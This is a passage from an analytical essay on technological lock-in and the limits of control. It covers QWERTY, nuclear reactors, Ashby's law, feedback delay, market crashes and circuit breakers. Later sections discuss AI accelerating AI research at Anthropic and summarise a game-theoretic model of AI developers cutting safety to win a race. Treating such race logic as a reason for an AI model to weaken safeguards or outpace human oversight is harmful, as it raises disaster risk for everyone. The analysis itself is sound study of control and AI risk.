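The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. As Arthur tells it, Christopher Sholes found in 1873 that an alphabetical key arrangement made his typewriter jam, and rearranged the keys so that the typebars for most words came up from different directions. The Remington sewing-machine factory made about 1,000 of the machines. Employers bought them, typists learned the layout, teachers taught it, and other manufacturers copied it.

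The economic historian Paul David made the case famous in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). He stressed that a keyboard is useful only with someone trained to use it. As more typists learned QWERTY, employers had more reason to buy QWERTY machines, which in turn gave typists more reason to learn the layout. Manufacturers adapted to the typists because changing the keys was cheaper than retraining people. David believed QWERTY was inferior to the layout August Dvorak designed in the 1930s. Arthur repeated a report that Dvorak's was 35 per cent faster.

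Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). The most favourable figures for Dvorak's keyboard came from a US Navy study during the Second World War, which they argued was badly designed and had probably involved Dvorak himself, then a naval officer. A 1956 study for the federal government found no case for retraining typists. They also argued that QWERTY had not won merely by being first, since it had faced many rival keyboards in its early years, including in public typing contests. In later work they accepted that earlier events often determine which of several equally good options is adopted, and that people may regret a choice that was reasonable when they made it. But they doubted that markets often get stuck with a technology when people know of a better one and switching would be worth the cost, because whoever owned the better one could profit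 by paying early users to adopt it.

Liebowitz and Margolis seem to have the stronger argument about keyboards. Anyone with a computer can now switch to Dvorak's layout in the settings without buying new equipment or persuading an employer, but very few people do. If the layout were a third faster, more professional typists would presumably have switched. This makes QWERTY a poor example of people being unable to steer a technology, since few people seem to want a different layout. It doesn't refute Arthur's model, which requires only that a leading technology become hard to displace.

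Nuclear reactors are a stronger case. Most of the world's power reactors use ordinary "light" water to cool the core and slow the neutrons, while other designs use heavy water, or gas and graphite. Robin Cowan argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990) that light water became dominant mainly because the US Navy had chosen it for submarines. The Navy wanted a compact reactor, which a power station doesn't need. But its programme gave American manufacturers years of experience with light water, so that design was the furthest advanced when the US government wanted civilian power stations quickly in the 1950s. Sales at home and in Europe added to that experience, and light water was well established by the time other designs were ready. Cowan noted that many considered light water inferior to the alternatives.

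Nobody can be sure that the light-water reactor was inferior, because no country built the other designs in comparable numbers, and a technology that loses early is never developed enough to show how good it could become. The same difficulty affects nearly every claim that an inferior technology won. France gave up its gas-graphite design for light water around 1970, which suggests strong pressure to switch, but Canada kept building heavy-water reactors, so a government willing to pay could resist that pressure.

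The reactor case also differs from Arthur's coin tosses in that a few identifiable officials made the decisive choice. They steered submarine propulsion very successfully and, without meaning to, did much to settle the design of the civilian power stations that later governments inherited. Lock-in to light water did not guarantee that nuclear power would grow. Orders for reactors in the United States stopped in the late 1970s, although light water had no serious rival there.

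### Institutions as part of the loop

Historians and social scientists have added organisations and laws to the loop to explain growth as well as market share. Thomas Hughes, a historian of technology, wrote that large systems acquire "technological momentum" as they age. A young system is open to outside influence, but over time it accumulates machines, trained specialists, investors and suppliers, all of which are worth most if the system keeps going in the same direction.

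Hughes developed the idea of momentum in a 1969 study of the German chemical industry. Before the First World War, engineers at BASF had learned to make ammonia at very high pressure, and the war made this a huge business because explosives needed nitrogen. After the war, the company had a large staff with a rare skill and less work for them. They applied the same methods to making methanol and later to making petrol from coal. By the early 1930s, oil had become so cheap that synthetic petrol could not compete. IG Farben, the combine that BASF had joined, could have closed the plant at a heavy loss, but in December 1933 it signed a contract with the new Nazi government that guaranteed the price and sale of the petrol. Hughes thought momentum helped explain how the company drifted into that partnership.

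His *Networks of Power* (1983) describes a more ordinary loop in electricity supply. Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's main electric company from 1892, had expensive generators that stood nearly idle during the day because most customers wanted light in the evening. He offered cheap daytime power to streetcar lines and factories. The extra sales justified bigger generators, which lowered the cost of each unit of electricity, and lower prices brought in more customers. In 1898 Insull urged fellow utility managers to accept state regulation of their prices in return for protection from competitors. Wisconsin and New York set up regulatory commissions in 1907, and most other states followed.

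In *Understanding Carbon Lock-In* (2000), Gregory Unruh built on histories like this one to argue that fossil-fuel technologies and the institutions around them had grown into a "techno-institutional complex". In American electricity, regulators approved new power stations to meet expected demand and allowed utilities to earn a return on the capital they invested. The new stations made power cheap and plentiful, households and firms found more uses for it, and forecasters projected still higher demand, which justified the next stations. Universities trained engineers for the industry, unions defended its jobs, and governments came to depend on the taxes. A rival technology therefore had to compete not only with the price of coal and oil but also with the laws, training and habits that had formed around them. Unlike Arthur's loop, Unruh's enlarges the whole market, but he didn't measure its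 gain, so his account can't be used to distinguish a system that would grow without further pushes from one that needs them.

Institutions can also change what a system is for, through the reverse adaptation of ends to means that Langdon Winner described. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977) he set out several forms that it takes in large systems. Such a system may:

- control the markets it depends on
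- gain influence over the politicians and officials who are supposed to regulate it
- look for a mission to match its capabilities
- promote the needs that it serves
- find or create a crisis that justifies its expansion

Insull's company promoted new uses for its electricity, and IG Farben found a use for its high-pressure plant. But in both cases, named managers made the decisions and their companies stood to gain, so the objection to treating an abstraction as an actor applies here too. Insull's regulators protected his company from rivals, but they could also limit its prices.

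Reverse adaptation can prevent a system from being corrected, because the people with authority to correct it adopt its goals as their own. A regulator who judges an electricity system by whether supply keeps up with demand will not see growing demand as drift, even if someone outside the industry wants to stop that growth. The system can then continue even if the gain of its feedback loop is modest, and an outside observer will find it hard to tell whether the regulator is unable or unwilling to steer it.

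However, the idea does not hold as a general law. It predicts that a large system that loses its purpose will find another. But most of the emergency shipyards that built American cargo ships during the Second World War closed soon after it ended, even though they had thousands of trained workers and a great deal of equipment.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies use their own models to build better models, so each improvement may speed up the next. Researchers are now trying to measure this loop as it runs. In September 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes an index of how much of this work AI does. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, which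 Anthropic describes as "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It at least collaborated with people (AL3 or above) on more than 90 per cent of the work, and did none of it without human involvement (AL5).

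Anthropic produced these figures partly with its own models. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records for July. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model then rated the level of automation. If models overrate the work of similar models, the result would be inflated. That bias is less likely to explain the rise since February if the same method produced both figures.

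Even an accurate figure for the share of work Claude leads does not give the loop gain. Suppose the tasks Claude leads used to take 26 per cent of the time, Claude now does them instantly, and people do everything else at their old speed, one task after another. The work as a whole would then go only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, which says that the parts nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole. Anthropic has met this limit in practice. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude writes so much code that human reviewers have become the bottleneck. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR who was speaking for himself, argues for similar reasons that the rise in code per engineer overstates how much research has sped up.

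Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to work out how strong the loop would have to be. They start with algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers find ways to reach the same capability with less computing. By one measure it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help to find better algorithms. The paper expresses each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows a 1 per cent change in another. The strength of this core loop is the product of its two elasticities. The economists then add the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, which may be negative if the easy ideas are found first.

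The paper defines self-sustaining acceleration as growth with a total elasticity above 1. This threshold resembles a loop gain of 1, but growth below it behaves differently. With a loop gain of 0.5, growth levels off at a ceiling. With a total elasticity of 0.5, growth has no ceiling, but its percentage rate halves by the time efficiency has quadrupled. With a total elasticity of 1.5, the percentage rate doubles over the same increase in efficiency. In both elasticity examples, the paper assumes that the number of researchers and the amount of computing stay fixed.

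To compare the model with data, Cunningham and colleagues measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI models. They calculated that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Using AI engineers' reports of how much the tools help them, they roughly estimated that each point has added about 9 per cent since coding agents came into use. They concluded that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" but appear to be strengthening, and that self-sustaining acceleration is still possible in the near future. Shortages of computing, data or human judgement could weaken the loops again as they speed up.

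Two months later, METR published evidence its staff had gathered inside Anthropic from August to October, with access to internal data and interviews with employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they did not rule out 1.3 or 3 times (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)). On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

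Employees using the most capable internal model gave far higher figures in informal polls, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, since people answered quickly and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company equally faster. The index may also be misleading. It covers tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI tends to do best, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look better.

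If METR's estimate is roughly right, AI has already made AI research at Anthropic much faster. This is compatible with the conclusion of Cunningham and colleagues, because a loop can double the speed of research and still be too weak to keep accelerating it unless the company adds more researchers and computing. Companies do add them, and better models help to pay for them by bringing in money from customers and investors. The 15 per cent threshold leaves out this wider loop. A company could therefore keep speeding up for years without the narrower loop ever sustaining itself, but it would still depend on people who could refuse to fund the next round.

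Outsiders could tell the two situations apart only if they knew how fast algorithms are improving inside the companies, how the companies divide spending between staff, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish such figures. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

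## What steering requires and how delay, speed and complexity defeat it

Chin and colleagues list four things that a controller needs to correct a self-reinforcing system. It must be able to set goals and change them when circumstances change. It must repeatedly sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. It must have requisite variety, which means having enough different responses, and strong enough ones, to deal with whatever disturbs its plans. The departments and people who carry out its decisions must have goals that fit its own.

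Organisations fail at each of these. A parliament that cannot form a majority for any bill keeps its staff and legal powers but can no longer set goals. A bus company's sensing fails if it plans routes from the data of its timetable app, because few elderly passengers use the app and the company may cut routes they depend on. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 was a failure of decision, because engineers had correctly identified the risk that its rubber seals would fail in the cold, but managers under schedule pressure launched it anyway. France's Maginot Line was well engineered but built in the wrong place, and the German army went round it through Belgium.

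The payments company Klarna automated much of its customer service with an AI assistant that lacked variety, and so did much worse with unusual cases than with routine ones. The assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for staff. Klarna sharply slowed its hiring, but its chief executive later conceded that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire. The American bank Wells Fargo had a problem with alignment. It rewarded staff for the number of additional accounts that customers opened, and staff opened fake ones. Managers could still raise the number of accounts, but they had lost control of what that number was supposed to measure.

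Most failures fit more than one heading. Chin and colleagues note that one can describe Challenger as a seal with too little capacity for cold weather, or as a goal of launching quickly that worked against safety. Their framework is therefore more useful as a checklist than as a way of finding the cause. It also doesn't specify how many responses are enough or how quickly the loop has to run, though one can calculate both for simple systems.

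### Too few responses

W. Ross Ashby worked out the minimum number of responses a regulator needs in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* by imagining a game. One player chooses a disturbance, the regulator sees it and chooses a response, and a fixed table gives the outcome. Suppose there are eight possible disturbances and four responses, and the same response to two different disturbances always leads to different outcomes. The regulator has to use at least one response for more than one disturbance, so it cannot always get the outcome it wants. At best, it uses each response for two disturbances and limits the outcomes to 8 ÷ 4 = 2. It would need eight responses to limit them to one. Measured in bits, which count the yes-or-no distinctions in a choice, the disturbances have a variety of 3, the responses have 2, and the outcomes have at least 3 − 2 = 1.

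This is a fact about tables, and Ashby stressed that no invention could overturn it. Klarna's figures were the wrong measure because they counted conversations, which shows how much work the assistant did, while Ashby's law concerns how many kinds of problem it could tell apart and treat differently.

The law assumes that the same response to two different disturbances always gives different results, but often the results are the same. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium, which can only raise or lower the rate of its random movements and still finds food and avoids many different poisons. It also rejects the popular version of the law, that a controller always needs as much variety as the disturbances it faces, because that version ignores buffering, which absorbs disturbances without a deliberate response. Haff's rule of control is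 close to the popular version and has the same weakness.

Ashby illustrated buffering by contrasting the tortoise, whose shell reduces many kinds of blow to a negligible disturbance, with a fencer who wears no armour and has to watch and parry every thrust. A government that tries to anticipate each new financial product is like the fencer. Making every bank hold more capital is more like giving the banks a shell, because the capital protects them even against losses that nobody foresaw.

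### Corrections that arrive late

A fencer also has to be quick. Let *y* be the amount by which some quantity exceeds the level a controller wants. Left alone, the excess grows at rate *a*. The controller removes it in proportion to the latest reading, which is already *τ* (tau) old, and *k* is the strength of the correction:

dy/dt = a·y(t) − k·y(t − τ)

If the correction is too weak, the excess keeps growing. If it is too strong, the controller keeps cutting after the excess has gone, then reacts just as late to the overshoot, and the swings grow wider. The best choice of *k* lowers the growth rate from *a* to *a* − 1/τ, so the excess dies away only if *aτ* < 1. *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* (2025) uses this equation to show that no strength of correction works once the delay reaches 1/*a*.

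A quantity that doubles every four months grows at a rate of (ln 2)/4, or 0.173 a month, so the longest tolerable lag is 1/0.173, about 5.8 months. The range of corrections that work shrinks well before that:

| Age of the reading | Weakest monthly correction that works, as a share of the excess last read | Strongest that works |
|---|---|---|
| No lag | just over 17% | no limit |
| 1 month | just over 17% | 146% |
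| 3 months | just over 17% | 42% |
| 5 months | just over 17% | 21% |
| 6 months | none | none |

A controller working from five-month-old figures must remove between 17 and 21 per cent of the known excess each month. A government that doubled its effort in response to bad news would make the problem worse.

A controller that misses the threshold can still slow the process, though it cannot stop it. With readings a year old, for example, the best proportional correction lengthens the doubling time from 4 months to 7.7 months.

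For any growth rate, the limit on delay is about 1.44 doubling times. Between 1950 and 2015 the world's stock of motor vehicles per head doubled every 23 years or so, which puts the limit at about 33 years. Governments can measure traffic and pass a law much faster than that, so slow reactions don't explain why they failed to steer car dependence. The explanation has to lie in their goals, their powers or the interests they answered to.

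### The least information that will do

Another theorem shows that a controller needs at least one bit of information per doubling to keep each independent runaway process within bounds. Several groups of control theorists worked this out around 2000, among them Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter, who published their version as *Control Under Communication Constraints* (2004). Suppose an official knows the excess only to within a range. By the next doubling, the range is twice as wide, and the answer to one well-chosen yes-or-no question returns it to its original width. With fewer answers than doublings, the official's uncertainty grows without limit, and so do the errors in the corrections.

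A short email contains thousands of bits, but the limit applies to the narrowest part of the loop, which in an institution is usually the decision. A committee that votes yes or no once a year on something that doubles every four months supplies one bit a year when it needs three, or thirty if ten unrelated things are doubling at that speed. More reports would not help if the committee still took only that one vote. It could do much better by voting on a number, such as a tax rate, since a choice among eight rates carries three bits.

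### Where these models stop applying

The delay limit assumes the controller reacts to old readings as if they were current. A controller with a good model can instead calculate where the system will be when the correction takes effect. *Finite-dimensional predictor-based feedback stabilization of a 1D linear reaction-diffusion equation* (2015) proves that feedback of this kind can stabilise an unstable system despite a delay. With a perfect model, the delay could in principle be any length.

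Errors in a model grow along with the process it describes. A process that doubles every four months becomes eight times as large in a year. A forecaster who believes it doubles every five months will expect it to grow by a factor of 5.3 and plan for a third too little. The forecast also omits anything new that happens during the year, which may have grown up to eightfold before the forecast is corrected.

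Linear models also leave out some features of real societies. Growth slows as it approaches a limit, people change their behaviour when they expect a new rule, and governments can go beyond proportional corrections, for example by banning a product outright. The models are most useful for checking plans that rely on watching a process and adjusting as it goes. Anyone who proposes such a plan should be able to say how old the readings will be and how fast the process is growing.

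### Machines that are unstable on purpose

Aircraft designers sometimes accept instability because it makes an aircraft more efficient or more agile. *Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003) describes the X-29, an experimental jet with forward-swept wings. At some speeds, any small pitch of its nose grew at a rate of 6 per second, doubling about every 0.12 seconds. The delay limit is then a sixth of a second, but people usually need about a fifth of a second to react. Stein compares flying the X-29 without automatic help to balancing a one-foot stick, which a pilot could not be expected to do for long.

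The computers that flew the aircraft took only 80 samples a second and its airframe bent, so the control system could reliably follow changes only up to a speed a little under seven times the growth rate. Several design teams failed to reach the normal safety margins, and the aircraft flew because the authorities relaxed its specification. Stein's rule of thumb is that the ratio of that speed to the growth rate should be at least ten. Applied loosely to something that doubles every four months, the rule would mean responding within about 17 days. This figure only roughly indicates how far a prudent engineer stays from the theoretical limit, because a lag is not the same thing as the range of speeds a controller can follow.

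Stein also explains why cleverer design doesn't remove the problem. Feedback that suppresses disturbances at some frequencies must amplify them at others. On a logarithmic scale, the total amplification equals the total suppression in a stable system, and exceeds it in an unstable one by π times the sum of the growth rates. He calls the conserved quantity "dirt" because a designer can only move it around.

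His other lesson is that every real controller's corrections have a maximum size, so it can bring an unstable system back only from a limited distance. If a regulator can remove at most 100 units a month of something that grows by 17.3% a month, the point of no return is 100/0.173, or about 577 units. Above that, the quantity keeps growing even if the regulator removes the full 100 units every month. The rising cost of reversing a locked-in technology is a similar effect.

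Chernobyl is Stein's main example. The reactor was stable at full power but unstable at low power, where more steam strengthened the reaction, which then produced still more steam. On the night of the accident in April 1986, operators were running it at 200 megawatts of heat, although the rules set a minimum of 700. They had withdrawn nearly all the control rods, leaving six to eight in the core where regulations required 30, and had switched off circuits that would have shut the reactor down. When the power began to rise, the controller drove its available rods in at full speed, but they had too little effect and acted too slowly. Stein estimates that the reaction grew no faster than a ten-foot broomstick falls, and most people can balance one of that length, so the rods' limited effect mattered more than their speed. An international review in 1992 added that the rods had a design fault,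 which made their first movement into the core increase the reaction.

A prototype of the Swedish Gripen fighter crashed in 1989 because its control surfaces could not move as fast as the computer required. Engineers rewrote the control laws, but a second Gripen crashed in 1993 for similar reasons. The next redesign succeeded. The engineers could learn by trial and error because each failure destroyed only one aircraft.

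### Collingridge's dilemma

Nobody can fully test how a technology will affect a whole society before it spreads. David Collingridge, a British philosopher of technology, described the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have formed around it, and change has become slow and expensive. He cites an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the worst problem was the dust that cars raised from untarred roads.

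Both parts of the dilemma correspond to limits described above. The harm takes time to appear, which is a delay in sensing, and the controller becomes weaker relative to what it has to correct. The delay condition also suggests that the dilemma should be mild when a technology grows slowly. If a technology's harms take ten years to show up, officials who react in proportion to those harms can keep up as long as the technology takes at least about seven years to double. If it grows faster, they would need a forecast, and Collingridge doubted that anyone could forecast social effects well enough.

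His own advice was to choose technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply, which usually means small units, short construction times and alternatives that remain available. This avoids the need for prediction, but somebody has to pay for flexibility before there is any sign of needing it, and a company whose rivals don't pay for it will find that hard to justify.

### Accidents that nobody could follow

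Collingridge's problem develops over decades, but the sociologist Charles Perrow studied failures that take minutes or hours. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that serious accidents are inevitable, though rare, in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. The parts of such a system affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see (interactive complexity), and each step follows so quickly from the last that there is little time to stop and think (tight coupling).

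His leading case was the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a relief valve stuck open on 28 March 1979. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Another instrument suggested there was too much water in the system, so the operators cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted. The operators were sensing, deciding and intervening throughout, but they misunderstood the state of the plant.

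Perrow thought such systems make contradictory demands on their operators. People close to a problem need freedom to improvise because the system is complex, but tight coupling requires everyone to follow a central plan at once. Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, replied that some organisations manage both. On the aircraft carriers they studied, officers followed strict ranks in routine work, but in busy periods authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, and any sailor could stop a landing. Their studies show that careful organisation can make accidents very rare. This doesn't refute Perrow, who claimed only that the accident rate never reaches zero, but his claim is weak except for systems where a single failure is intolerable.

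Kevin Kelly went further than the Berkeley group in *Out of Control*, arguing that people gain intelligent control by letting machines regulate themselves. This worked for the X-29, whose computers all served one aim. It has also been tried in financial markets, where the machines serve many different owners.

### Two mornings' worth of damage in minutes

At 2:32 pm on 6 May 2010, an American fund company started a computer program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the joint report that the two US market regulators published that September, the program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It finished in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of that size had taken more than five hours.

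High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings, while the price fell 1.7 per cent. Each firm's software kept that firm's risk within limits, but none of it aimed to regulate the market as a whole.

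At 2:45:28 an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to recover. Share prices kept falling a little longer. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index of large companies was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent, but by about 3 o'clock it had regained most of what it had lost in those minutes. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of moments before, some at a cent a share, and the exchanges later cancelled them. The selling program may not have been the only cause. A London trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty in 2016 to manipulating the same market with orders that he meant to cancel, and economists still disagree about how much each contributed.

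The failure at Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, was simpler. Before the market opened on 1 August 2012, a technician copied new software to seven of the firm's eight order-routing servers and missed the eighth. On that server, a signal used by the new software switched on an old function that Knight had not used since 2003 and that no longer stopped when an order was complete. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, found in 2013 that the firm had made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million, about $10 million a minute, and sold itself to a rival within months.

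Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before trading began, but the emails had not been set up as alarms and nobody acted on them. While looking for the fault, staff made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which started the old function on those too.

The delay condition fits only the first of these cases, the flash crash of 6 May, in which selling led to more selling. Knight's position grew more or less steadily, so its losses were roughly proportional to how long it kept trading. At $10 million a minute, it would have lost about $50 million if it had stopped after five minutes, and it would probably have survived. To stop, it needed a switch and someone with permission to use it, but it didn't need to predict anything.

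### Slowing the process down

The exchange in Chicago stopped trading, which gave people time to look. It did not need to be faster than the trading programs or to understand them better. The delay condition depends on the product of the growth rate *a* and the lag *τ*, so a controller that cannot shorten its own lag can still get below the limit by reducing the growth rate. Market rules of this kind, known as circuit breakers, also need very little variety. Like the tortoise's shell, a circuit breaker gives the same response to a mistyped order, a fraud and a panic.

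The United States already had market-wide circuit breakers in 2010, but they halted trading only if the market fell by at least 10 per cent, and after 2:30 in the afternoon a 10 per cent fall was not enough. From June 2010, regulators introduced pauses in trading for individual shares that moved 10 per cent in five minutes. Moving price bands replaced these pauses from 2013, and the market-wide thresholds became falls of 7, 13 and 20 per cent in the S&P 500.

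They have worked unevenly since. On 24 August 2015 the price bands set off 1,278 trading halts in 471 shares and funds. Many of these were exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of other shares. The halts removed information that traders needed to correct prices, because they could not tell what a fund was worth while parts of its basket were not trading. Some funds fell far below the value of their holdings.

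China had a worse experience with circuit breakers. On 4 January 2016 its exchanges began using a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent fall. Falling prices triggered both halts on the first day. Three days later the market closed after less than half an hour, and regulators suspended the rule that evening. Because the thresholds were so close together, anyone who feared being unable to sell after a second halt had a reason to sell as soon as the first one ended, so the rule probably added to the self-reinforcing selling it was meant to stop.

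In March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread, falls of 7 per cent halted the whole American stock market for 15 minutes on four days. On 9 March the S&P 500 fell little further after the halt, closing 7.6 per cent down, but on 16 March it went on to lose 12 per cent. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market, and found no sign of a rush to sell ahead of them. Its members were judging their own rule, and nobody can observe how the market would have behaved without it. But there was no repeat of the trades at a cent a share. The halts were never meant to reverse the market's fall, which ended only after the Federal Reserve announced very large purchases of bonds on 23 March.

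Circuit breakers can also miss a failure or cause one. A breaker triggered by price moves would have caught only part of Knight's trading, because the price moved by less than 10 per cent in most of the 154 stocks. In June 2024 a fault in the system that publishes the price bands halted trading in about 40 shares on the New York Stock Exchange, and Berkshire Hathaway's most expensive shares, worth over $600,000 each, briefly appeared to have lost more than 99 per cent of their value. Perrow had warned that safety devices, though meant to control complexity, also add to it.

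A pause also has to do little harm. Investors can do without a share price for 15 minutes, but a city cannot do without electricity for long. Few of the systems that society depends on can therefore be paused in this way. A pause must also cover everyone. The five-second stop in Chicago worked partly because that exchange was the only place to trade the contract. On the same afternoon, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in many of its shares under its own rule, and computers sent the orders to other exchanges that had no such rule.

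## How competition narrows what controllers can choose

In the crash of May 2010, the New York Stock Exchange had a control that worked only on its own floor. Competition can limit every controller in an industry in a similar way. Each can change what its own organisation does, but not for long without falling behind the others. The reason is selection pressure, the tendency of competition to enlarge organisations that behave in one way and to shrink or remove those that behave in another.

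### Conquered, outgrown or imitating

Dafoe attributes the apparent autonomy of technology to selection pressure on whole societies, and calls this mechanism military-economic adaptationism. Societies use technology in different ways, and some ways bring more wealth or military power than others. Over time, the societies that gain this power conquer or outgrow the rest, or the rest see the danger and imitate them.

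Japan is an example of imitation. For more than two centuries its rulers kept most foreigners out and had little need for modern weapons. In 1853 American warships steamed into the bay below Edo, now Tokyo, and the rulers could not stop them. The government that took power in 1868 built railways, shipyards and a conscript army, and in 1905 Japan defeated Russia. No foreign power had forced Japan to industrialise, but if it had chosen not to, it would probably have lost its independence, as many of its neighbours did.

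This account avoids the main objection to Ellul's because its actors are ministers and generals who want their country to survive, rather than technique itself. It also implies a limit that Ellul's account lacks, since practices that affect neither wealth nor power can vary freely. However, if the account is right, it is hard for outsiders to tell when a government is unable to steer, because a government that imitates its rivals stays in office and signs every order itself, as it would if it wanted the result.

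### A gap in growth

How quickly selection works depends on how much restraint costs. Suppose that half of an industry, measured by sales, belongs to firms that hold back in some way, for instance by testing their products for longer, and the other half to firms that don't. If both groups grow continuously and the restrained group's growth rate is lower by *d*, its share of the industry after *t* years is

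1/(1 + e^(dt))

With a gap of 5 percentage points a year, the restrained group has about 27 per cent of the total after 20 years. With a gap of 50 points, it has under 8 per cent after five years.

These shares do not depend on the overall growth rate. If the restrained firms grow by 3 per cent a year, they will be 82 per cent larger after 20 years, and their managers may well feel that restraint has served them. But the firms will have lost most of their influence over what the industry does. Investors who expect this loss can also bring it forward by moving their money immediately.

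The calculation assumes that the difference between the groups lasts, that growth depends on this difference, and that no rule changes the rewards. The table shows what happens to the example with the 5-point gap when one of these assumptions fails.

| What changes | Restrained group's share after 20 years |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27% |
| The other firms adopt the same restraint after four years | 45% |
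| Restraint turns out to cost no growth | 50% |
| A tax costs the unrestrained firms 3 points of growth | 40% |
| A tax costs the unrestrained firms 7 points of growth | 60% |

Restrained firms can also abandon their restraint, which ends the difference between the groups. Their share then stops falling, but no restraint is left in the industry. Japan made the equivalent choice, and firms can make it long before any of them fails.

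Whether restraint slows a firm's growth at all is an empirical question. Some customers pay extra for a product they trust, and a firm that tests for longer may avoid a ruinous recall. Ford may have been right to fear losing buyers if it gave up SUVs, but wrong to fear losing them if it improved the SUVs' fuel economy.

### Racing for a single prize

Some contests end when one competitor wins. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ (mu), with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If it doesn't work, there is a disaster.

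Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If two teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, and µ and *e* both equal 1, a team that lowers its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by one point. At a safety level of *s*, a win is worth *s* to the team and a loss is worth nothing, so the higher chance of winning adds 0.01 × *s* to its expected payoff. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now one point more likely to fail, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. Cutting safety therefore benefits a team as long as *s* is above 0.5, and both teams end up at 0.5. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.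 For *n* teams, the equilibrium level of safety is µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

In this example the race ends in disaster half the time, although either team could choose complete safety. If one team did so alone, its chance of winning would fall from 50 to 12.5 per cent, while the risk of disaster would fall only from 50 to about 44 per cent. Neither team can eliminate the risk alone, but if both chose complete safety, there would be no disasters and each would still win half the time.

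The risk also depends on how many teams there are and what they know. Raising µ to 4 makes skill matter much more than cutting corners, and with *e* still at 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 45% |

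Knowledge is dangerous here because it helps teams judge when skipping precautions is worth the risk. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. When everyone's capability is known, the strongest team always wins, but it drops its precautions if the runner-up is close behind. Lower enmity between teams reduces the risk in every case. Halving enmity cuts the 23 per cent figure to 12 per cent.

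Adding teams usually increases the danger, but not always. When each team knows only its own capability, with *e* at 0.5 and µ at 6, the risk is about 2 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks in this situation, and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

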